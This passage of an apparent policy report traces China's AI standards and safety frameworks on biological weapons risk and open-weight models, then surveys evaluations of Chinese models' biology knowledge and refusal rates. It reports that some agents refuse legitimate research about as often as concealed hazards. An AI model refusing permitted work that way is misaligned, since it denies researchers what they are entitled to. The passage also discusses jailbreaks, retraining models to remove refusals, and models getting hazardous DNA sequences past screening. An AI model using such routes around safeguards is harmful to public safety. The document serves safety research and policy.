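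Under the rule on refusals, a model should also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and answer all others normally. Someone working on a weapon could ask, without mentioning the purpose, why a cell culture keeps failing. The question looks like ordinary biology, so under this rule the chatbot should help. A model that refused it would also refuse many honest students and researchers. Weighing that harm against the danger would require tests designed for biology, and TC260-003 has none.

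### What changed in the 2025 standard

TC260 then helped turn the document into a national standard. The weapons sentence was already missing from the main text of the draft published in May 2024, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024). The draft instead has an overview that names cybersecurity, data security and personal information as the key issues. In a note to its translation, CSET comments that the standard is mainly meant to prevent content that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

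The final version is GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The State Administration, which oversees national standards, issued it with the national standards body on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and several universities helped draft it. Neither this English translation nor the Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

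The published texts do not explain the deletion. Assessors cannot easily check whether a company has paid attention to a risk, so the drafters may have thought the instruction unsuitable for a technical standard. TC260 also covered weapons misuse in its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, so the deletion does not show that the committee had stopped worrying about it. Still, the warning was no longer in the standard, which companies use for their assessments, but in the framework, which they can ignore without penalty.

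The drafters also dropped a rule that had more practical effect. TC260-003 required a company that built a service on someone else's foundation model to use one that its developer had filed with the authorities. In the case above, if the Shanghai laboratory had never filed its model, the Hangzhou company would have had to choose another model or ask the laboratory to file.

This rule put some indirect pressure on developers of open models to file them if they wanted Chinese companies to build public services on the weights, and it put foreign developers that had not filed at a disadvantage. But the rule affected only use in China after release. A laboratory could post its weights without ever filing, and people could still download them for research or for services abroad.

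The 2025 standard omits the rule on filed models, but the Interim Measures still require foundation models to come from a lawful source. A model downloaded under a licence that allows commercial use seems to meet that requirement, and the Measures do not require the model to be filed for its source to be lawful. However, the standard does not expressly withdraw TC260-003, so an official handling a filing might still ask whether the underlying model is on file.

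The 2025 standard kept most of the tests and their figures but changed their status. The 90% pass mark for answers is in its body, while the refusal rates, the sample sizes and the list of 31 risks are in appendices marked as reference material. The State Administration for Market Regulation also made the whole text a recommended standard. The text mentions filing only in the introduction, which presents the document as support for filing and for testing and evaluation. A company could therefore depart from the appendices more easily than from the body, though regulators may still use the figures as their working benchmark.

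The standard has one new part on models that run outside a company's servers. A provider that installs a model on users' devices must activate the service through official channels, review generated content on the device, keep safety logs and push security updates when the device goes online. A phone maker can do this for a built-in assistant, but a developer that posts weights publicly cannot. If these duties covered downloads, they would amount to a ban on open weights. However, they are written for service providers, and nothing in the text suggests that the drafters intended such a ban.

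### Draft AI laws and the Cybersecurity Law

A general AI law could have covered developers directly, and scholars who published drafts of one tended to favour open source. In April 2024 a team led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, released the second version of its model AI law. The team proposed exempting people from liability if they gave away open-source AI components and clearly explained the components' functions and risks. Developers of complete, free open-source systems could have had their liability reduced or removed if they showed they had proper safety and compliance arrangements. Another group of legal scholars had published a draft in March 2024 that also favoured open source.

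These proposals have no legal force, and they offer relief from liability after something has gone wrong. They might have encouraged developers to describe risks openly, since openness would help protect them. The Academy's team also proposed a negative list of AI activities that would need a permit. Models able to help make a biological weapon would have been an obvious candidate, and a permit requirement could have limited their release if lawmakers had applied it to publication.

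China still had no general AI law in late 2026. The State Council had included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. In the meantime, the government regulated AI through rules on particular services and risks.

Parliament added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure. It also calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and assessment, and safety supervision. It gives developers no specific duty, does not create a permit for releasing models, and does not mention weights or weapons. Its main value for a regulator is as a legal basis the CAC could cite for rules on assessing AI risks.

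### The four conditions

The Interim Measures bind providers and allow regulators to suspend a service, but they do not apply to developers who only publish model weights, and biological risk is not what triggers them. Of these instruments, only TC260-003 mentions biological weapons, in a sentence that the assessment does not cover.

| Instrument | Binds? | Applies to weight release? | Biological trigger? | Can stop or condition release? |
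|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 AI plan and 14th Five-Year Plan | Not on companies | Only as encouragement for open source | No | No |
| Interim Measures (2023) | Yes | No, on the more natural reading | No, the trigger is a public service | No, only a service |
| TC260-003 (2024) | Not by itself, though filing gives it weight | No | Mentioned, but with no test | No |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, though regulators can use it in filing | No | No | No |
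| Scholars' draft AI laws | No | Yes, mainly through lighter liability | No specific one | Not as drafts |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment (2026) | Yes, but with no specific duty for developers | No | No | No |

Adding a biological test to GB/T 45654 would be fairly simple. The drafters could add help with dangerous pathogens to the list of risks, give it its own pass mark and have specialists write the questions. That would make the assessment of public chatbots more useful, and many leading open models would be tested because their developers also run chatbots. But like any rule on chatbot services, it would not cover publishing model weights.

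## From the first Framework to the second, September 2024 to December 2025

TC260 left biological weapons out of its 2025 standard for public chatbots but covered them in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 published the first version in September 2024 and the second a year later. In between, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that won users around the world, and the government promoted open models abroad. The second version expands the warning about weapons and adds one about criminals who misuse open models. Both versions are guidance, so neither requires developers to keep dangerous models private.

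### Weapons in the first version

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024, during China's annual cybersecurity week. It divided the risks of AI into those inherent in the technology, such as biased training data, and those that arise when people use it. It proposed technical measures against these risks, broader policies for government and industry, and advice for developers, service providers and users.

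TC260 placed the weapons entry among the risks of use, under the misuse of dual-use items and technologies. It wrote that AI could seriously endanger national security and public health by "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The entry also covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit software flaws.

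In TC260-003, the technical document on chatbots from earlier in 2024, the committee had only told providers to watch for people using AI to create biological or chemical weapons. The Framework entry adds nuclear weapons and missiles, and explains that the danger arises because an attacker would need less skill. Researchers try to measure the same effect in experiments with novices. The Framework's explanation fits a chatbot better than a biological AI model, because someone using a protein design tool probably already has scientific training.

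Four of the measures TC260 recommends relate to weapons. TC260 wrote them for AI systems in general, and most stop working once people can download a model's weights.

| Measure in version 1.0 | On a hosted service | After people download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training | Works if the developer can identify the data | Still helps, though a user can train the model on the missing material |
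| Limit a service to its intended use and remove features that people might abuse | The company can enforce the limits on its servers | Users can remove the limits or add features |
| Trace how people use AI systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction | The company can check accounts and requests | The developer cannot see what users do |
| Obey export controls when providing models abroad | Depends on existing export law | Any duty to get a licence arises before the upload |

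Excluding weapons data from training is the most important of these measures for open models, because it changes the weights themselves. In the research that Bengio and colleagues cite, this kind of protection also held up best against later tampering. But in the table of risks and measures at the end of version 1.0, TC260 pairs weapons misuse only with limits on services and tracing of use. It lists the exclusion of weapons data under improper training data and data leaks. This may only reflect how TC260 sorted the table, since the measure itself names the weapons. Still, a developer who looked up weapons misuse there would not find the data exclusion, only two measures that cannot work on a downloaded model.

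TC260 also did not define "sensitive data". The developer of a general language model could reasonably remove instructions for making a listed virus more contagious, but it is less clear whether it should remove papers on how that virus infects cells, which vaccine researchers also need. The developer of a biological AI model would have to decide which genomes to leave out, and a model trained without any human virus genomes would be of little use for predicting new variants. TC260 did not list the material to exclude or provide a test to check that a developer had excluded it.

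The measure on export controls comes closest to limiting release. TC260 said that anyone who provides a model abroad should comply with export law, and publishing weights worldwide arguably counts as doing so. But the measure added nothing to the law, and TC260 did not specify whether a public upload needs a licence.

### Open source in the first version

TC260 listed a risk from shared models in a separate entry under risks to cyberspace. Companies often build products by adapting someone else's foundation model, and a security flaw in that model can pass to all the products built on it. The entry covers closed models as well as open ones, since some developers let customers adapt a model that stays on the developer's servers.

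It is unclear whether a model that would help with a dangerous pathogen counts as having a security flaw. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Mandarin generally uses the same word for security and safety, which favours counting it. But TC260's measures for this entry fit a narrower reading, because they concern tampering with a model while it is running and the lawful handling of personal information and important data in its output.

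In version 1.0's passage on supply chains, TC260 recommended that China "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms" and work with others on chips and software. It was responding to the risk that "certain countries" would use export restrictions to cut off supplies, a worry about foreign technology that had also shaped China's earlier software plans. TC260 made no exception for models with dangerous capabilities.

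TC260 suggested registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities pass a threshold, and those used in specific industries. These systems would need safety protection from design through maintenance. A strict version of this requirement would be hard to combine with open weights, because developers cannot maintain copies they do not control. But TC260 did not set the threshold, and the abilities it named are general. A small protein model would probably fall below any threshold based on them, and so avoid registration unless officials added biotechnology to the list of industries.

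TC260 also advised developers to test their models regularly, cover many situations and write detailed reports with plans for improvement. It did not tell them to test whether their models would help with weapons, or say what result should make them hold a model back. It wanted commercial models to be able to revert to an earlier version if necessary, which a company can arrange on its own servers but not on the computers of people who have downloaded the model.

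### What DeepSeek-R1 changed

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Anyone could download its weights. Webster writes that R1's success showed China was less far behind than foreign observers, and probably many officials in Beijing, had assumed.

R1 did not need to be the best model available to have this effect. According to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, R1 and DeepSeek's V3 model were appealing because they were free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes.

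Open release gave the government benefits that a closed chatbot could not easily have matched. Webster argues that the DeepSeek and Alibaba models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, which may create goodwill and bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. Cheap open models also put pressure on the high prices of American competitors while the United States was restricting China's access to chips. Start-ups had their own reason to publish weights. The chip shortage left them with too little computing power to serve many users while training the next model, and people who run a model themselves do not use the developer's hardware.

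The AI plan of 2017 had already endorsed "open source and openness", so none of this required a new policy. Webster notes that officials now also use the phrase for open weights, though it still has a broader meaning. After R1, officials could point to a successful product.

Chinese officials were soon promoting open-source AI in diplomacy. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #21* reports that an official from the China Association for Science and Technology presented open-source AI as a Chinese contribution to other countries' capabilities. In May 2025 the foreign ministry hosted 37 representatives of 35 developing countries at a Beijing workshop on building AI capacity.

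China may also have had a domestic motive. Officials had warned of "disorderly competition" in AI, and Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* treats these warnings as an indirect signal in favour of open release, because companies that share models spend less on repeating each other's training. This is plausible, but officials worried about wasteful competition could equally decide to support fewer developers.

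The success of open models also gave TC260 more reason to think about their risks. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a report in the state newspaper China Daily, describes the preface to the Framework's second version. The drafters cited powerful reasoning models and the open release of efficient lightweight models as breakthroughs that had exceeded expectations. They said the open releases had made AI much easier to deploy. Such releases also let more people use AI where no company can supervise them.

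It is hard to say how much of this was due to R1. Other developers were releasing open models at the same time, and Webster's account of what officials think is partly conjecture, based on a year of conversations with Chinese and foreign experts. The safest conclusion is that R1 made open weights far more valuable to the government, so any later limit on them would mean giving up more.

### The Action Plan and "AI Plus"

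The World AI Conference in Shanghai published the first of two major policy texts that followed, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), dated 26 July. Its 13 points are addressed to governments, companies and researchers everywhere. In the fifth, on openness, the *Action Plan* calls for cross-border open-source communities, secure platforms, shared basic resources and lower barriers to innovation. It also calls for a compliance system for open source and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities.

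The tenth point covers safety. It proposes timely risk assessments, different levels of management for different risks, a system for testing AI and plans for emergencies. It also proposes exploring ways to trace the use of AI services to prevent misuse. None of the 13 points mentions biological weapons or any other kind of weapon.

The fifth point aims to "enable the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources", which implies that sensitive ones may need different treatment. A government could use this wording to limit the release of a model able to redesign a dangerous virus, on the grounds that it is sensitive. But the document does not define the term, which could equally refer to military technology or trade secrets. The proposed guidelines for open-source communities are similarly open to interpretation. They might one day call for hosting sites to check models for dangerous biological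 capabilities, or they might cover only malware in the code.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned a session at the same conference about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI found the Action Plan's safety proposals detailed but its implementation unclear. Implementation is easier to see for open-source AI, since companies were already publishing models. A report from Fudan University lists the supply of open-source models among the ways China is acting on the plan.

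The State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy and society. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), in *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书*, describes the intended effect as a flywheel in which innovation leads to applications, which lead to more innovation. The academy, a state research institute, adds that rapid adoption creates new risks and that industry lacks a systematic framework for dealing with them.

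The opinions instruct officials but do not bind companies. A clause telling developers to keep dangerous biological models private would have had no legal effect on them until a ministry with the necessary powers turned it into a rule. Neither text therefore makes openness legally conditional on biological safety, and the Action Plan does not recommend such a condition.

### The second version beside the first

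Under the guidance of the CAC, TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the Framework on 15 September 2025, about three weeks after "AI Plus". Leading laboratories, universities and companies took part, including Alibaba and Huawei, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

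The table compares the main passages on weapons, open models and grading. The details of version 2.0 come from Sheehan and Singer, from Jiang and, for the grading scheme, from SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons risk | Misuse of dual-use items and technologies | "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons |
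| Who might misuse AI | "Non-experts" | Extremists and terrorists |
| How AI would help them | They would need less skill | Training data may contain basic weapons knowledge, and retrieval tools can supply more |
| Training data | Exclude sensitive data on these weapons | The same measure in the same words |
| Models that others build on | Flaws in a foundation model pass to later models | Open-source models can spread and amplify defects, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models" |
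| Response to that risk | Protect running models from tampering and control the output of sensitive data | Strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models |
| Grading | A general call to classify and grade AI systems | Five levels of risk, based on three factors |

The weapons entry shifted its focus from the attacker's skill to the knowledge in the AI system. According to the passage that Jiang quotes, terrorists could use AI to acquire know-how and even to design, make and use these weapons, which would undermine "existing control regimes". Those regimes mostly cover materials, equipment and technology that a supplier transfers to a known recipient. The concern applies especially to open models, because anyone can copy their weights without dealing with a supplier. But the quoted passage does not mention open models or propose extending export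 controls to weights.

Sheehan and Singer describe the entry as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably acquire knowledge with both civilian and military uses during training. If that is right, developers cannot fully follow the advice on training data, and the practical question is how much they have to remove.

### Retrieval tools and the limits of filtering data

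The drafters' concern about retrieval points to a second problem with filtering, which is that a model can use facts that were never in its training data. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question.

If a developer removes all papers on a certain virus from a model's training data and publishes the weights, a user could still collect the same papers, connect them to the model on a private computer and ask for a single procedure that combines them. The developer could not block the documents or the answer, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

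Filtering may still help. A model that has learned little virology might misunderstand the papers or fail to notice a missing step, and some of the most dangerous details may not be in any public document. But retrieval makes filtering less effective than the advice to exclude data implies. TC260 identified this danger in version 2.0 but kept the old measure, which is not enough on its own.

### Open models as a source of misuse

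Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Part of the discussion develops the older point about flaws that pass from one model to the next. Version 2.0 also warns about "malicious models", which can be made even from a model without defects. A criminal could take a model that refuses dangerous requests, train it on examples of obedient answers, and use or sell the altered copy.

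The matching measure deals mainly with the older point. Assessing how flaws spread can help a company decide whether to build on a certain open model, but it does nothing to stop a criminal from retraining that model. Sheehan and Singer find the response unsatisfying. For biological misuse, it omits the most useful test, which is to remove the model's refusals before release, as an attacker might, and then measure how much the altered version helps with dangerous biology.

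Version 2.0 has more advice for the other stages of a model's life. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts over 30 measures, including the ability to restore an earlier version, security checks on outside tools, activity logs and watermarks. The drafters also recommend emergency controls that can shut a system down. A company that runs its own chatbot can follow such advice throughout, but a developer that only publishes weights loses most of its control at release, and whoever runs a copy then decides whether to follow the advice.

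### The grading scheme

In version 1.0, TC260 called for AI systems to be graded by risk, and in version 2.0 it explained how. According to SESEC, the grade depends on the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. The five levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. Ten days after the release of version 2.0, according to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. The drafters want regulators in each sector to adapt the scheme to their field.

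Open-weight models are hard to grade on these factors. Before release, a model has no users outside the company and no single application. A month after release, one person may be using it to summarise contracts and another to plan experiments. The developer could grade the model on its most dangerous likely use, but then nearly every capable general model would rank high. If users graded their own applications instead, the grades would come too late to affect the release.

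A specialised biological model could score low for a different reason. If only 30 laboratories used a model that designs viral proteins, and it could do nothing outside its field, two of the three factors would suggest a modest risk. The rating would then depend on the third factor, the application scenario. A health or agriculture regulator could give the scheme a biological trigger by specifying that work on dangerous pathogens is always an extremely serious risk, whatever the number of users.

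Even then, a grade has no regulatory consequences until a rule specifies them. A regulator might require more tests at the highest level, forbid public download, or only ask for a report. In addition, the proposed standard concerns AI applications, according to the title SESEC gives for it, and it is not clear that publishing weights counts as one.

### How much the second version shows

Sheehan and Singer regard version 2.0 as a significant change in how China's AI policy experts see risk. It is not binding, but they expect it to influence later standards and possibly regulation. They reach these conclusions partly because the CAC guided the work and many of the country's leading specialists contributed. They also think the drafters were writing mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 launched the document at a Chinese cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting where China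 presented a different AI initiative, although its English translation and its citation of a Chinese diplomatic initiative might suggest it was meant for foreigners.

The best evidence of the Framework's practical influence is the standards work that followed version 1.0. Within four months, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards for labelling AI-generated content were in effect by the time version 2.0 appeared. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) also found that plans for technical standards in early 2025 included frontier risks, the dangers of the most advanced models.

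Labelling is a weak precedent for weapons, though, because it helps the authorities control information. Sheehan and Singer themselves say that control of political content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. The chatbot standard is a closer comparison, and the final national version omitted the weapons warning that had appeared in the earlier technical document.

A less hopeful explanation for TC260's repeated updates to the Framework is that guidance may be taking the place of law for now. Geopolitechs observes that the CAC has not hurried to issue more binding rules since those on generative AI, and that it maintains its influence through TC260's annual revisions. TC260 would publish much the same text whether it was preparing a binding rule or avoiding one, so the text alone does not show which explanation is right.

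Some of the concern predated 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* found that version 1.0 of the Framework gave substantial attention to frontier risks. The clearest additions in 2025 were the details about terrorists and retrieval and the recognition that people could use open models for crime.

Chinese commentators drew attention to the extreme risks. Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy and gave the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction as an example. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new version a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website, though Wang was speaking mainly of keeping AI under human control. The CAC published the commentary, which suggests that it was at least comfortable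 with this reading.

Other parts of the government were more selective. China's official white paper on arms control raised the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals but no other AI-driven weapons misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. It therefore left out biology, which one would expect such a document to cover. Scholars kept working on the subject, and in March 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups, after discussing it with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

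All this is good evidence that specialists close to the government took weapons misuse seriously by late 2025. It is much weaker evidence that the government intended to restrict open models in response. Sheehan and Singer judge that China still gave more weight to development than to risk, both in practice and in its official language.

### Whether the two risks meet

Version 2.0 warns that a model may contain weapons knowledge and that criminals can retrain an open model to serve them. Together, these warnings imply that publishing such a model's weights could help someone build a weapon. The natural next step would be to advise developers to withhold the weights of models that fail a biological test.

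In version 1.0, TC260 did not use weapons misuse as a reason to limit openness, and it covered weapons and open source in separate passages that do not mention each other's subject. Sheehan and Singer discuss version 2.0's treatment of the two risks under separate headings and report no passage that gives weapons misuse as a reason to limit openness. They were writing about these subjects, so they would probably have mentioned such a passage. The measures they quote concern training data and the assessment of flaws, and neither involves keeping a model private.

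The drafters may have preferred making open models safer to having fewer of them. Webster makes the general point that a government worried about biological misuse does not have to ban open weights. It could require developers to filter training data or train models to refuse, and Chinese officials might consider that sufficient. TC260's advice on data fits this approach. Whether it is adequate depends on how well such safeguards survive when users alter the model.

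Both versions of the Framework fail the first of the four conditions because a developer can disregard them without penalty. The "AI Plus" opinions and the Action Plan fail it too. Judged by the other conditions, the Framework is also far from a workable rule. It covers biology in the weapons entries and the advice on training data, but its remarks on open models are about flaws and crime in general. No measure in version 1.0, and none that Sheehan and Singer report from version 2.0, lets an authority stop a release or makes publication depend on a biological test.

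The advice on training data would need the least change to become a binding rule that sets a biological condition for releasing model weights. A State Council regulation could, for example, prohibit anyone from publishing a model's weights until an approved laboratory has confirmed that the training data exclude a defined list of material on biological weapons. The drafters would have to decide what belongs on the list and how a laboratory could check trillions of words of training data. TC260 had answered neither question in 2024. It issued version 3.0 of the Framework in September 2026.

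## What tests show about biological capability and safeguards in Chinese open models, 2025 to 2026

In the second version of its Framework, TC260 warned that AI models can hold knowledge useful for weapons. Outside researchers have since tested how much of this knowledge Chinese companies' open models have and how readily the models share it. On written questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses, the leading models from Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba score well above human experts. They also refuse far fewer dangerous requests than the most cautious American models. It is much less certain that they would help a novice make a weapon, and in a small trial with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, most users made no progress.

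### Three tests of GLM-5.2

The Beijing company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, a general language model, on 16 June 2026. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested the model and found that its cyber and biology skills were a few months behind those of two closed American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on a TechCrunch article, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

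Dual-use tasks have legitimate purposes, and a model that refused them all would be of little use to a vaccine laboratory. GLM-5.2's refusal rate of zero shows that these tasks did not trigger its safeguards, but not whether it would answer an openly malicious request.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* on 8 July 2026. CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own servers and asked the model a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but many more than the American ones, and in more detail. Publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, often made its answers less detailed. CAISI scored only whether the model answered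 and how much detail it gave, so a confident but wrong answer would count against it as much as a correct one.

CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only its trained refusals. This is the right comparison for judging misuse risk, because someone planning misuse can choose between a filtered American service and an unfiltered Chinese download. It is a poorer guide to how well Z.ai trained its model, and CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's hosted service might give different results. CAISI did not test any copy whose refusals someone had removed, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The "malicious models" in the Framework's second version, which criminals retrain for their own purposes, would be easier to misuse.

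In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, tested 52 models through APIs. Fifteen specialists there wrote 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. The team sent each question to each model ten times. GLM-5.2 refused 33.4% of the dangerous questions.

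SaferAI's figure of zero and SecureBio's figure of a third do not necessarily conflict. CAISI saw a similar split in its cyber tests, where GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but none of the ten tasks that involved developing software attacks. The model may react more to how dangerous a request sounds than to what the work would achieve. If so, its refusals would be less likely to stop users who word their requests carefully.

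### Scores on biology questions

The widest comparison of Chinese models is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the American developer Reflection AI. The company tested eight Chinese models alongside its own open-weight model, Beam, and four others. The table gives the scores it reported for Chinese models on four sets of written questions.

| Test | Questions | Reference score for human experts | Chinese models' scores |
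|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | Kimi K3 59.3%; Qwen 3.8 Max 59%; DeepSeek V4 Flash 47.7% |
| Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | Kimi K3 47.9%; Qwen 3.8 Max 43.4%; DeepSeek V4 Pro 38.2%; GLM-5.3 37.5% |
| Virology methods and troubleshooting | 107 | 21.1% | GLM-5.2 56.4%; DeepSeek V4 Pro 52%; Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6 50.5% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | 31% | GLM-5.2 60.7%; Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max 60% |

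Three of the tests are multiple choice. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks all the correct ones and no others. In the molecular biology and pathogen tests, the experts answered only questions in their own fields, which makes the models' lead more impressive.

The scores on the research problems deserve more caution because three language models marked the written answers, and all three, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, were also among the models being tested. They marked the answers against notes by human experts. The virology scores don't cover the 172 questions that depend on images, which Reflection AI left out. This omission matters because a person whose experiment has failed often has to judge what a sample looks like.

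Reflection AI also gave the models two computer tasks with DNA sequences. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in every attempt at designing fragments that a laboratory could order and join together, a routine skill in biology. The other task measured whether a model could get hazardous sequences past DNA companies' screening. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%. That is worrying because screening is one of the main checks left once someone has a dangerous design. But each task used only ten sequences, nobody ordered any DNA, and language models again graded the screening task.

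These findings are not unique to China. Beam came first on the pathogen test with 61%, and all 13 models beat the experts' reference score. Different companies led on different tests, with GLM-5.2 doing best in virology and Kimi K3 on the research problems.

This makes it risky to infer biological ability from overall rankings. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and it later judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for the same two models, but it covers only cyber skills.

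Reflection AI stood to benefit from this comparison. It was about to release Beam and judged the model by its marginal risk over other open models, so the more capable Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 looked, the easier Beam was to justify. That is no reason to doubt the scores, which come mostly from tests that SecureBio designed, but it shows how one company can use another's release to justify its own. Bengio and colleagues' warning that small increases in risk can add up applies here, because each new model raises the baseline for the next.

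### How often the models refuse

None of the eight Chinese models that Reflection AI tested refused more than 35.9% of SecureBio's dangerous questions. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% and Beam refused 64.6%, so open-weight models can refuse most such questions, at least until someone alters them.

Marshall and colleagues found an even wider range of refusal rates among their 52 models. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate, 5.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 were both below 30%, but so were several Western models, including the French company Mistral's, at around 10%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 series. Refusal rates differed more between a few closed, heavily protected models and the rest than between Chinese and Western models.

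Small differences between these refusal rates mean little. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1% of the dangerous questions in SecureBio's test and 61.3% in Reflection AI's, although both used the March 2026 version of the question set. The two teams used different language models to judge the answers, and Reflection AI ran each question three times instead of ten. This 14-point gap for one model suggests that a regulator should not rely on a difference of that size between two models. The gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far too large for such differences in method to explain.

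DeepSeek's models may well have gone through China's security assessment for public chatbots. The assessment does not require any questions about biology, so a model could pass it and still answer almost everything SecureBio asked.

SecureBio's results also show how a high average refusal rate can hide a weak spot. The four Claude models with the highest refusal rates all did badly at refusing the same group of dangerous questions, which accounted for more than 40% of the questions these models should have refused but answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question in the group. Marshall and colleagues withheld its subject for safety reasons.

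A model with a high refusal rate may also be refusing harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98%. Its mistakes were mostly on subjects close to the dangerous ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 set-ups in which an AI agent carries out research tasks, using 61 legitimate analyses and 46 fictional projects that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate work and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Many agents refused legitimate work at least as often as they refused the concealed hazards, so their refusals were not a sign that they could recognise danger.

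One permissive model can undo much of the benefit of strict ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions, and adding five other permissive models raised the total only to 388. A strict American service therefore does little to keep such answers from someone willing to download another model. A Chinese rule that bound only some developers would have the same weakness.

Companies can strengthen the safeguards on their hosted services after release, but they cannot do this for downloaded copies of a model such as GLM-5.2. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, a few weeks after their first test, its refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. Google's service, rather than the model itself, produced none of the refusals in the first test and almost all of them in the second.

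### From answers to laboratory work

Scores on biology questions measure what a model can answer when asked the right question, and refusal rates measure how often it declines to answer. Neither measures whether the model helps a person get further towards a weapon than they would without it. SecureBio's refusal test, for example, counts any substantive reply as an answer, even if it is wrong or incomplete.

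Reflection AI tried to measure more directly how much the models help people. It gave 20 people with no scientific background and no education beyond undergraduate level five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Ten could use only Kimi K3 for help and ten only Beam, and an expert marked the plans. The Kimi K3 users scored 6.6 on average and the Beam users 0.4, but eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

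Most novices scored zero even with the help of a model that scores about twice the experts' reference figure on pathogen questions. A zero could have several causes, such as a refusal, a wrong answer or a participant who did not know what to ask. Multiple-choice tests remove the last problem because they provide both the question and the possible answers.

The trial is too weak to support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help, because every participant used an AI model and there was no comparison group without one. The user who scored 56 is also hard to dismiss, since a catastrophe might need only one successful attacker and the median is a poor measure of how well the most successful user did. However, one person's score could be a fluke, and nobody tried the plan in a laboratory.

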